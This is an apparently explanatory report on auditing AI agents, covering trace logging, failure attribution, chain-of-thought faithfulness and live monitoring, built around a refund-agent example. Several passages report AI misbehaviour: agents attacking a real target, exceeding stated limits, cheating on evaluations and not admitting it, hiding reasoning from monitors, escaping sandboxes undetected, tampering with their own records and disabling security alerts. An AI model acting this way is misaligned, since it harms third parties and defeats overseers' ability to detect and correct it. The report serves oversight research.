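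Shah and Kathrotia also describe agents that use one approval several times because they retry a step or resume after a crash. Counting the uses of each approval reveals this reuse. Recording intermediate files also helps trace a failure to its cause. In a study of software changes that passed their tests but contained security flaws, judges agreed least about where a flaw began when the trace included only the final file.

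Logging software can also miss whole categories of events. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) describes a logger for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that ran only after successful tool calls. It never recorded failed commands, so its developers had to register it for a second kind of event.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their own, more detailed records on 120 runs with deliberate faults. A program traced 98.3% of the faults to the right step with these records and 10.8% with records modelled on OpenTelemetry's spans. When they removed the fields that link each piece of information to its source, the rate fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. They designed both the records and the faults, so the result shows that these fields suffice for these faults, but a shop may not be able to trace 98% of its real failures with them.

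### Why simple rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs

Missing information also affects automatic checks. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five rules to stored runs from AgentDojo, a public test of whether agents obey malicious instructions planted in the material they read. Each rule requires an approval before one kind of risky action: destroying data, switching off a protection, moving money, sending information out or changing a setting. With GPT-4o as the agent, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

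Kekatos and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the stored runs, which contain no approvals or timestamps. Without approvals, each rule flagged every action of its kind, including ordinary bank transfers. The missing timestamps cannot have contributed to the false alarms, because the rules accepted an approval from any earlier point in the run. But they did prevent the researchers from testing rules with a time limit, such as one requiring consent within the past 24 hours.

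An extra field for approvals would not have solved the problem either, because every AgentDojo run has a single user message, which sets the task, and the user cannot approve anything the agent later proposes. The policies in τ-bench, by contrast, require the agent to ask before making a change. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 stored τ-bench runs, but only in the customers' messages, and they found no approval tools when they searched for them. A deployer therefore has to design a step at which someone can approve an action, and then record what that person approved.

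More detail about each action reduced false alarms. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule against unapproved transfers flagged 44% of harmless runs. A narrower rule flagged only transfers to payees that had not appeared in earlier account data. It reduced false alarms to 24% of harmless runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs. Across 700 harmless runs with various models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms.

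### Protecting the record

A rule that relies on earlier records gives an attacker a reason to falsify them. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line in each run that listed the attacker as a known payee. The narrower rule then missed 94% of the transfers it had previously flagged. This attack stopped working when they changed the rule to trust only payees returned by a look-up the agent had actually made. An attacker who controlled the service behind the look-up could still succeed.

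The agent must also be unable to edit the log. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the harness write each record, because the model may misreport what it read or did. They also recommend that the harness write to a store the agent cannot change.

A hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different code. Each record rᵢ receives a hash that also depends on the one before it:

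hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes $240 to $210 in span 8, the record no longer matches its hash. Recalculating that hash breaks the match with span 9, so they would have to recalculate every later hash too. A person who controls the whole store could do this, so the organisation should regularly copy the latest hash to a system under separate control. It can also use the copy to check whether anyone has deleted the most recent records.

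A chain cannot reveal that an event was never logged or that an entry was false from the start. Chains are also far from standard practice. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works and found little reporting of records protected against tampering.

### Privacy, retention and cost

The shop's traces contain names, addresses and complaints. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing identifiers with keyed hashes, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. Order 7702 then has the same code in every trace, so an engineer can follow the order without learning its number. An ordinary hash gives much weaker protection, because anyone could hash every possible order number and look for a match.

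An investigator cannot read a customer's message from its hash, so the shop still has to keep the full text. It can hold the text in an encrypted store with restricted access and put only the hash in the chain. When the retention period ends, the shop deletes the text and the chain remains valid. Shah and Kathrotia add that an organisation must keep any conversation that contributed to an agent's long-term memory for as long as that memory exists. Laws may also set minimum or maximum retention periods.

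The basic records are small and quick to write. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, they averaged 524 bytes and typically took 12.5 to 81.6 millionths of a second to write. For the shop, 10,000 daily conversations with nine spans each would produce about 47 megabytes of records a day.

Storing the model's full input at every step takes much more space than storing each piece of the history once, because the harness sends the model the whole history each time. If each of 200 steps adds 2 kilobytes, the full inputs for one run take about 40 megabytes. Storing each piece once takes about 0.4 megabytes, plus a list of the pieces used at each step. Agents that work from screenshots need more storage, and Shah and Kathrotia estimate hundreds of megabytes or more for a run with a thousand recorded events.

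### Finding the responsible component and step

Failure attribution identifies the component responsible for a failed run and the decisive step. Researchers measure how often a method names the correct component and how often it names the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the first measure is coarser, since an agent takes many actions and a method can pick the right agent but the wrong action.

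The usual starting point is Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, each marked with a responsible agent and step. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the best of the three original methods found the exact step in only 14.2% of cases.

Who&When records what each agent wrote but leaves out the input it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers could not reliably identify the cause of failure from such logs in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. They collected 220 failed runs with full traces from three systems and compared five methods of finding the cause. The figures below are averages across the three systems, for methods that also received the task's correct answer.

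| Method | How it works | Correct component | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | A model reads the whole trace and names the step. | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Step-by-step | A model reads one more step at a time and decides whether an error has occurred. | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Binary search | A model repeatedly chooses the half of the trace that contains the error. | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Agentic | A model with search tools opens the parts of the trace that it wants to examine. | 65.9% | 30.3% |
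| Agentic with reruns | The same model also tests its suspicions by rerunning the system. | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Chen and colleagues measured the value of full traces by removing the inputs and the system description from the same 220 runs. The agentic method's accuracy fell from 30% to 17% in identifying the exact step and from 66% to 54% in identifying the component. The all-at-once method's accuracy fell from 28% to 16% for the exact step. The runs were the same, so the missing information must explain the drop. In the coffee machine case, an engineer with only the outputs of the model calls could not tell whether the order tool had listed the two prices separately.

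Errors near the start of a run can be especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others, attribution found the exact step for 8% of failures that began in the first third of the run and 52% of those that began in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning mistake may show no effect until much later.

### Following information through the run

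*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a dependency graph, which links each step to the later steps that used its output. The method first links obvious pairs, such as a tool request and its result. A model then adds links where one step relies on the content of another. Next, the method marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements, traces where their errors came from and where they spread, and chooses the decisive step from these candidates.

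In one Who&When example, agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and the answer at step 19 was five instead of six. The table contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, but the second agent left it out of the comparison. Following the links from step 19 back to step 12 shows that the information was correct until step 16.

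On Who&When, DeFA found the exact step in 48.9% to 52.7% of cases, depending on the model that ran it. The best of seven other methods reached 39.1% to 43.5% with the same models. All-at-once still found the exact step in only 14.7% to 17.9% of cases, so newer models alone have improved this method little. All-at-once came within one step of the correct one in about 46% of cases, which suggests that it often found the right part of the trace but named a neighbouring step.

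Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark whose failures were made by putting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). On 300 of its text runs, DeFA found the exact step in 76.3% to 80.3% of cases and all-at-once in 68.3% to 71.7%. Changing the benchmark raised all-at-once's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, a larger difference than between any two methods on either benchmark. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. A shop should therefore expect results closer to those on natural failures, where even the best method misses the exact step about half the time.

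The expert labels used as correct answers are uncertain. When Chen and colleagues' experts first labelled the runs independently, their agreement on the decisive step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They settled uncertain cases by discussion. A reasonable expert might therefore accept some of the answers counted as a method's errors.

### When two errors are both needed

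The overpayment for the coffee machine required two mistakes. The model proposed too high a sum, and the employee approved it without checking. The overpayment would not have happened if the model had proposed $210 or if the employee had checked the sum.

Common definitions of the decisive step give different answers in this case. Deng and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would make the run succeed, which here is the model's proposal in span 5. Chen and colleagues look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. They blame a later checker if its job was to catch the error, so their decisive step is the approval in span 6. Two methods could therefore locate the failure in different parts of the process, even if each applies its definition correctly.

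*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead proposes listing every plausible cause, with a reason for each. This suits the coffee machine case better, because the shop needs to know about both weaknesses. If the shop corrects only the model's instructions, the next wrong proposal will reach an employee who may approve it without reading it. A single label is still useful when engineers want to count failures by component, as long as they always apply the same definition.

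Even a complete list of faulty steps can leave out the most useful repair. The refund tool could have compared the $240 with the price of the returned item and rejected the payment. The tool worked as designed, so no span records an error by it, and an engineer has to notice that the check is missing.

A run can also contain two errors that would each cause a failure on their own. Suppose the agent had refunded the wrong sum and also sent it to the wrong card. Correcting only the sum or only the card would leave the refund wrong, so under Deng and colleagues' definition the run would have no decisive step. To find the cause, an engineer would have to correct steps two at a time, and the number of pairs rises from 36 in a nine-step run to 1,225 in a 50-step run.

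### Rerunning from an altered step

An engineer can test a suspected cause by restoring the situation just before a step, changing that step's output and letting the rest of the run continue. In the coffee machine case, the engineer restores the order database, changes the proposal from $240 to $210 and uses a stand-in for the refund tool so no money moves.

A single rerun proves little, because the outcome may differ by chance. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed one message by a second in ChatDev, a system of agents that writes software. Runs took about 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only 6.6 seconds. A few very slow runs must have raised the average, and some of them might have been slow without the delay. The engineer therefore needs several reruns with the change and several without it.

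The starting point of a rerun determines what it can show. The results below are invented.

| What stays the same | What the reruns measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything up to and including the $240 proposal | How often later steps catch the error | 1 of 10 refunds correct |
| The same steps, with the proposal changed to $210 | Whether the correction prevents the failure | 10 of 10 refunds correct |
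| Everything before the proposal, which the model writes again | How often the model makes the error | 7 of 10 proposals correct |

The difference between one and ten correct refunds is strong evidence that the proposal mattered. The seven correct proposals show that the model makes this mistake only some of the time, so an engineer who repeated the run once would probably see nothing wrong. Ten reruns still give only a rough estimate because, as with clean test runs, even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 74%.

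To run the test, the engineer has to replace the employee with a simulated colleague or a volunteer. A substitute more careful than she is would catch the $240 more often, so the first row would understate how easily the error gets through in the real shop.

Information from the original run can also leak into a rerun. To save time, the servers that run a model may keep some of its earlier calculations. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which calculations kept from an abandoned attempt changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the text of that attempt was no longer in the model's input. Clearing the stored calculations fixed every case, so each rerun should start in a new session.

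Reruns improved Chen and colleagues' agentic method only slightly, raising the number of correctly identified steps from 67 to 73 out of 220. The method mostly replayed single steps and could test only the suspected causes it had already picked from the trace. Reruns are therefore more useful for confirming or rejecting a suspected cause than for finding one.

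## The agent's written reasoning as evidence

The trace of the coffee machine refund shows that the model proposed $240 instead of $210, but not why. If the harness also stored the text that the model wrote before the proposal, an engineer might find the reason there. "Order 7702 came to $240, so refund $240" would suggest that the model missed the customer's wish to keep the grinder. "Refunding the grinder as well will avoid a second complaint" would suggest that it interpreted her request correctly but offered an extra $30 of the shop's money to avoid a complaint. The tool calls are the same in both cases. A clearer instruction on partial returns should fix the misreading, but it would do little to stop an agent from overpaying customers to avoid complaints.

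An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, shows how much an agent's written reasoning can add. In July 2026, agents in AISI's cybersecurity tests attacked real targets. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* describes the most severe case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos attacked an open-source software project that it wrongly took to be related to the test. The model at first ruled out one line of attack because it would cause real harm. Later it wrote that events were "happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and carried on. A log of its actions would show the attack, but not that the model had recognised the target as real.

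In a separate simulation of cyberattacks, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra often acknowledged the limits of its task in its reasoning and then exceeded them, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. This reasoning shows that the model had not simply overlooked the limits. Even so, it exceeded them substantially less often when the testers stated that anything not listed was out of scope.

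But a model can also act without writing down why. It performs a large calculation to produce each word, and only the words reach the trace. Training that rewards correct results encourages text that helps the model reach them, even if that text leaves out some of what influenced the model. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes tests in which AISI ran five leading models 475 times each. All five cheated, for example by looking up answers online. The models often did not discuss the cheating in their reasoning, and some wrote hardly anything at the step where they broke the rules. When AISI asked them afterwards, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time.

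### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Suppose the refund agent pays $90 for the lamp that arrived 41 days ago because the customer threatened to post a bad review. It could write any of the following before paying.

| What the agent writes | Legibility | Faithfulness | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The limit has passed, but she threatens a bad review, so refund." | Clear | High | A monitor can catch the violation from the text alone. |
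| "The lamp arrived faulty, so the limit does not apply." | Clear | Low, because the threat is missing | A monitor has to check the claim against the policy and the order. |
| "41>30, rvw thrt, rfnd" | Poor | High | A monitor can catch the violation if it can interpret the shorthand. |
| Nothing | None | Nothing to assess | A monitor has only the order record and the tool calls. |

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text, and faithfulness is how closely the text reflects what produced the action. Monitorability is how well an observer can identify particular aspects of the agent's behaviour, such as harm, from the available evidence. It therefore depends on the observer and the rest of the trace as well as the text. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise includes actions, outputs and other available evidence in its definition of monitorability.

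A program that compares the delivery and refund dates would catch all four versions, so the shop does not need the reasoning to enforce this rule. The reasoning matters more when the action is permitted but its purpose is not. If the shop lets its agent send goodwill vouchers, a $10 voucher looks the same in the log whether the agent is apologising for a late parcel or buying the customer's silence.

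### Raw reasoning and summaries

Customers who rent a model usually see a summary of its reasoning, written by another model, instead of the raw text. In the lamp example, the raw text might be the first line of the table, while the summary reads "Weighed the refund policy against the customer's concerns". Nobody could detect the violation from that summary, even though it is not false.

The summarising model can also fail to produce a summary. According to Obsolete, Mythos's reasoning during the attack on the open-source project was so deceptive that the model assigned to summarise it apparently refused, replying that it would not help with such thinking. Anyone who read that reply would at least know that something was wrong.

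Each layer can lose information. If 60% of violations are visible in the raw reasoning and the summary keeps the relevant passage in 80% of those cases, a reader of the summary can find only 48% of violations. Most of the research on reasoning uses raw text, so a deployer with access only to summaries should expect a monitor to do worse than the published figures. The shop should label each stored passage as raw or summarised, so that an investigator does not treat a gap in a summary as proof that the model never considered something.

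### Testing faithfulness with a planted hint

Because researchers cannot directly observe everything that influenced a model's answer, they can add an influence themselves and check whether the reasoning mentions it. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change. They measure faithfulness as the share of these cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint.

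The shop could do this with the lamp case. It runs the case ten times unchanged, and the agent refuses the refund every time. The shop then adds a note to the customer's record saying she is a friend of the manager, and the agent pays the refund in eight of ten runs. If the reasoning mentions the friendship in two of those eight, the score is 25%.

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind that Anthropic ran in April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, and the models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hints. Developers have long since replaced the models tested, so the results establish that the problem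 exists but not how common it is now.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava challenged the measure in July 2026. They showed that a hint can influence the written steps even if the text never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. In the lamp case, the note about the friendship might lead the agent to look for exceptions to the 30-day limit, find one that covers damaged goods, and pay on that basis. The written argument would then have led to the payment, although the agent would not have looked for the exception without the note.

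This reply weakens the claim that most such explanations are invented. But it is less reassuring to someone who wants to know why the shop's money went to the manager's friends, because the reasoning still does not mention the friendship. The test is therefore still useful as a measure of what a reader can learn from the reasoning, even if it exaggerates how often the reasoning is invented.

Chance also affects the score. If the agent had paid in one of the ten runs without the note, about one of the eight payments in the runs with the note would probably have happened anyway. The reasoning for that payment could accurately leave out the note, but the test would count it as unfaithful. Testers need repeated runs without the note to estimate the size of this error.

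### When the explanation comes after the answer

Another way to test faithfulness is to compare when a model settles on an answer with when its text reaches one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, using nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems. After each written step, they used a technique called the logit lens to convert the model's internal activity into a probability for the correct answer. They treated the model as committed once that probability passed 30%, and checked whether the text had already stated the answer.

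The two agreed on only 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches the researchers detected, the internal answer had already settled, but the model kept writing what looked like deliberation. When the researchers replaced the text of such steps, the accuracy of the final answers changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

The refund agent might therefore decide to refuse immediately and then write a page weighing the rules. An engineer who searched the page for the sentence where the agent made its decision would pick the wrong one, because the agent had decided before writing any of them. The page may still give the right reasons, just as a shop assistant who knows the answer immediately can explain it correctly afterwards.

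Another limitation is that the measurement tracks only the probability of the correct answer. It cannot show when a model has settled on a wrong answer, which is the kind of decision an investigator most needs to explain.

### Measuring whether a monitor catches violations

A deployer ultimately needs to know how often a monitor that reads the reasoning will detect a violation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of tests for this purpose. The company used them to study how monitorability changes with the amount of reasoning, with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, later published most of the data and the code for the main score, called g-mean²:

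g-mean² = (share of violations flagged) × (share of harmless runs left unflagged)

The earlier grader that flagged 15 of 20 faulty conversations and 8 of 80 sound ones would score 0.75 × 0.90, or 0.675. A monitor that flags every run or no runs scores zero. A monitor that flags runs at random can reach 0.25, so a score near that level is no evidence of skill.

Some of the tests resemble the hint experiment. Researchers change something in the model's input and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the behaviour. If the change has almost no effect, the result mostly reflects random differences between runs. Guan and colleagues added a filter that makes the estimates more robust to such cases. It uses cross-fitting, in which researchers choose the cases with one part of the data and calculate the score with another, so that the same lucky run cannot both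 get a case selected and raise the score.

OpenAI concluded that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. This finding is about the models and monitors of 2025 and may not hold if either changes.

### How far models control their reasoning text

A monitor would lose much of this advantage if a model could control what its reasoning contains. OpenAI worried that models with this ability might alter their reasoning when they knew someone was watching, and so look safer in tests than they are. In March 2026, its researchers and colleagues at three universities published a study of this ability, which they call controllability. They gave models problems with instructions about how to reason, such as to avoid the word "chromosome" when reasoning about a genetics question, and counted how often the models complied in their reasoning.

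The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports scores for control over reasoning from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives a top score of 15.4% for the same study. On either figure, models had less control over their reasoning than over their final answers, where they followed comparable instructions 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 flagged its own use of a forbidden word and then used the word four more times.

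Larger open models had more control, while longer reasoning and harder problems reduced it. Reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers reduced control more than tenfold. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the score by no more than four percentage points. OpenAI found these results encouraging, and wrote at the time that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor.

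GPT-6 Astra's results looked very different six months later. The scores below, from Financial Express, are for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words).

| Model | Reasoning changed as instructed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In March, OpenAI had reported a score of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 on reasoning of 10,000 characters. That score cannot be compared directly with the later ones, because control falls as the text gets longer. The scores showing the rise from 1.7% to 60.9% can be compared with each other, since all three models were tested on the same range of lengths.

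Astra also wrote much less reasoning in some tests after OpenAI told it that a monitor would read the text. At the highest reasoning settings, some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning. A monitor that reads only the reasoning has nothing to examine in such a run, so the trace of actions is the only evidence.

These results concern what Astra can do and mostly come from tests in which it was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI reported no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside unrelated text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

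### Monitorability at the end of 2026

AISI measured the same problem across several developers. During its tests of unreleased models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that make agents monitorable. They concluded in December, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Earlier that year, Jordan Taylor had said that, in his personal view, people could usually catch models that deliberately did something bad, for example by reading their reasoning, but that this could become much harder with more capable models.

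凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test from the study that measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before, the equivalent was at most about six minutes.

A monitor can read only the reasoning that a model writes down. Comparing 41 days with a 30-day limit takes almost no calculation, so even a weak model can break the shop's refund rule without leaving a written trace of the decision. As models become able to do harder reasoning without writing it down, they also become able to commit more complicated violations without leaving a trace.

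AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test used explicit instructions, so it does not measure how often a model would omit something without being asked.

Monitoring actions instead does not fully solve the problem. In another simulation, AISI let models try to escape a restricted computing environment while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest of these environments, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A more recent model from a developer AISI did not name reached 32%. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

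The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to take part. Undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the rate for the released model could be much lower.

Other developers have reported similar declines. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. OpenAI, as quoted by Zvi, says that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. Yet monitors still have uses. OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to tamper with their own records or weaken the monitoring of internal work, but that their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that any agent had successfully falsified its reasoning. AISI considers monitoring useful where a violation is hard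 to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, though it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### How design and training affect the text

In a study published in November 2026, OpenAI researchers examined what made reasoning less transparent in the company's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to Инк, a Russian business publication, they found that growing ability was only part of the cause, and that architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power also contributed. These factors can all be present without a developer training directly on the reasoning text, a practice that carries its own risks.

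Developers and deployers can sometimes pay for more computing to get an agent that is easier to monitor. Earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to produce the extra text. A shop could pay for that extra computing when an agent issues refunds, and use the cheaper option when an agent recommends products.

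The researchers also caution against reading too much into controllability, because in some of their tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. The 60.9% for Astra is therefore a warning sign, but it does not measure how many violations a monitor would miss.

In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) found that scale can make written reasoning more informative. The model had to track four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing down every letter's position after each swap. Xin replaced one of these written states with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the final answer followed from the wrong state, the model had relied on the text.

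Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters gave answers that followed the altered step 16% to 18% of the time, and those with 14 billion did so 97% to 100% of the time. Some small models failed because they could not do the puzzle. But when Xin counted only cases where the model had been right up to the altered step, the rate for versions trained further to follow instructions still rose with model size, from 44% to almost 100%. From 4 billion parameters upward, this further training made almost no difference.

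These results seem to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that much written reasoning has no effect on the answer, probably because the tasks differ in how much they require writing. Without written steps, none of Xin's capable models did better than chance once there were four or more swaps. Models can solve some of Li and colleagues' problems before they finish writing. Agreement varied widely across those problems, averaging about 75% over the nine models on a task of tracking shuffled objects, which resembles Xin's puzzle, and 27% on a planning task.

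Xin's data also show that scale can have the opposite effect. On puzzles with only two swaps, the success rate without written steps rose from 9% for the smallest of the further-trained Qwen3 models to 58% for the largest. Larger models thus relied more on written steps for hard puzzles but less for easy ones. AISI's mathematics results suggest that models can now do much more without writing, because the problems Astra solves that way are far harder than a two-swap puzzle. Xin tested only one artificial task and no model above 14 billion parameters, so the study supports monitoring where a task exceeds what the model can do internally, but does not show where that limit lies for a current agent.

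Training can help in other ways. Reinforcement learning with checked answers reduced models' control over their reasoning in the March study, and Li and colleagues cite work in which training aimed at faithfulness improved it in controlled settings. Xin cites a 2026 study by Young of 12 open models, in which training method and model family were better predictors than size of whether a model would acknowledge a hint. A deployer therefore cannot infer from a model's size, or from the results of an older model in the same family, how much its reasoning will reveal.

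### When reasoning made a monitor worse

Giving a monitor more information can also make it less accurate. Exame reports an AISI test in which GPT-6.2 Astra examined simulation records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions and 51% when also given the full reasoning.

According to Exame, OpenAI's safety report on the model does not state how many records AISU used or why the monitor did worse. If both percentages come from the same records and are rounded to whole numbers, there were at least 37 records, the smallest number that gives both 19% (7 of 37) and 51% (19 of 37). Even with 37, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap, unless the records were repeated runs of a few scenarios.

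The two percentages also leave out false alarms. A monitor that missed 51% of violations could have a g-mean² of at most 0.49, even if it never flagged a harmless run. Adding the reasoning therefore lowered this score too, unless the monitor that was given only actions flagged more than about 40% of harmless runs, which would be a very high rate of false alarms.

One possible cause of the monitor's errors in the AISI test is that the agent's reasoning gave the monitor an innocent explanation for the agent's actions. This would fit the result, but nobody has shown that it caused the errors. People can be influenced in the same way. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, who warn that human reviewers tend to accept an agent's account of what its code is meant to do. Another possibility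 is that the monitor paid less attention to the actions because the reasoning was so long.

AISI points to a different risk, that models from the same family may share blind spots. This could help explain why an OpenAI monitor missed violations by an OpenAI agent, but it does not by itself explain why the monitor missed more after it received the agent's reasoning. If the two models tend to argue in similar ways, that might have made the reasoning especially persuasive to the monitor. Giving the same records to another company's model would help test this, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

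Reasoning has helped monitors in other tests. Exame mentions research presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in which monitors that read the reasoning found problems that they missed when they saw only actions. OpenAI's 2025 results also suggest that reasoning helps. Reasoning could both help and hinder a single monitor, depending on the violation. In the invented example below, the monitor does better with reasoning when the actions look innocent, and worse when the actions already reveal the violation.

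| Violations in the test | Caught from actions alone | Caught from actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the actions | 90% | 60% |
| Hidden by innocent-looking actions | 10% | 50% |
| A test with nine visible violations for each hidden one | 82% | 59% |
| A test with nine hidden violations for each visible one | 18% | 51% |

AISI's test resembles the third row, since the monitor caught 81% of violations from actions alone. Adding the reasoning could have raised that rate by at most 19 percentage points, but could have lowered it by as much as 81. A test of the goodwill vouchers would resemble the fourth row, because the log looks the same whatever the agent's purpose.

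Reading an agent's reasoning does not always help when its actions look innocent. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail precisely when the reasoning is the main clue. An agent that writes nothing suspicious about the voucher it sent may have had a good reason to send it, or may have left out a bad one. So an admission in the reasoning is strong evidence of a violation, but an innocent explanation is only weak evidence that there was none.

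The shop can measure the effect on its own agent. It needs conversations in which people have established whether the agent broke a rule, including both visible and hidden violations. It then runs the monitor on the actions alone and again with the reasoning added, and compares the missed violations and false alarms for each kind. It could also keep both checks and send a conversation to a person if either flags it. On AISI's records, this would have missed no more than 19% of violations, because the reasoning could add flags but not remove any. Staff would have more false alarms to review.

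## Monitoring live agents and reviewing alerts

A monitor that reads stored conversations can also read live ones, when there is still time to act on what it finds. The shop has to decide which runs to check, how suspicious a run must look before a person reviews it, and what that person may stop. Because bad runs are rare, even an accurate monitor can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

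### From a record to a decision

The harness sends the record of a run to the monitor, either during the run or when it ends. The monitor scores how likely the agent is to have broken a rule. If the score passes a threshold, a slower and more careful model examines the run, and if that model also flags it, a person reads the trace. The person can dismiss the alert, pause the run, reverse an action or take a tool away from every copy of the agent.

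The shop can check every run or only a sample. If it reads a random 5% of its 10,000 daily conversations, it can estimate how often the agent explains a refusal badly, but it has a 95% chance of missing any particular duplicate payment. It makes sense to run a coded rule that takes little compute on every conversation that moves money, and to sample the rest for problems with tone or clarity.

Customers' reactions can reveal faults that no one has written a rule to catch. OpenAI has used reasoning models to find conversations in which users reacted, sometimes unconsciously, as though the model had not helped them. For example, a customer who replies "but I'm keeping the grinder" has pointed out an error in her refund, although the money may already have been sent.

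An alert shows only that someone should review the agent's activity. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers building on its models, warns that monitoring can flag legitimate activity and miss real problems.

Alerts also need a channel that the agent cannot disable. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled the security alerts.

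### Checks before and after an action

An agent's action can be held until a rule, a model or a person approves it, or checked afterwards from the record while the agent carries on. The value of checking afterwards depends on how quickly someone responds and whether the action can be undone.

| Harm | Check before the action | Alert 15 minutes later | Review the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email gives one customer's address to another. | Can prevent it | Too late for this email, but can stop more | The shop can only warn the customer. |
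| The agent refunds $240 instead of $210. | Can prevent it by comparing the prices | The shop may be able to cancel the payment. | The shop can ask for $30 back. |
| The agent issues a duplicate refund every minute. | Can prevent them all by looking up earlier refunds | Can stop the agent after about 15 | The shop has hundreds of payments to recover. |

Checking everything in advance would prevent the most harm, but it would delay every customer, and each false alarm would block a legitimate request. A check that wrongly stops 1% of harmless conversations would block about 100 of the shop's customers a day. If the shop applied the same check only to the 2% of conversations with the largest refunds, it would block about two.

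OpenAI's guide takes a similar approach. The company's monitoring runs asynchronously, so the agent does not wait for the result, but the monitor can stop a conversation when it finds a potential problem. The guide tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

Some monitors can intervene during a response. OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, an index of its research, lists classifiers that read a model's internal activity and help interrupt violations in real time.

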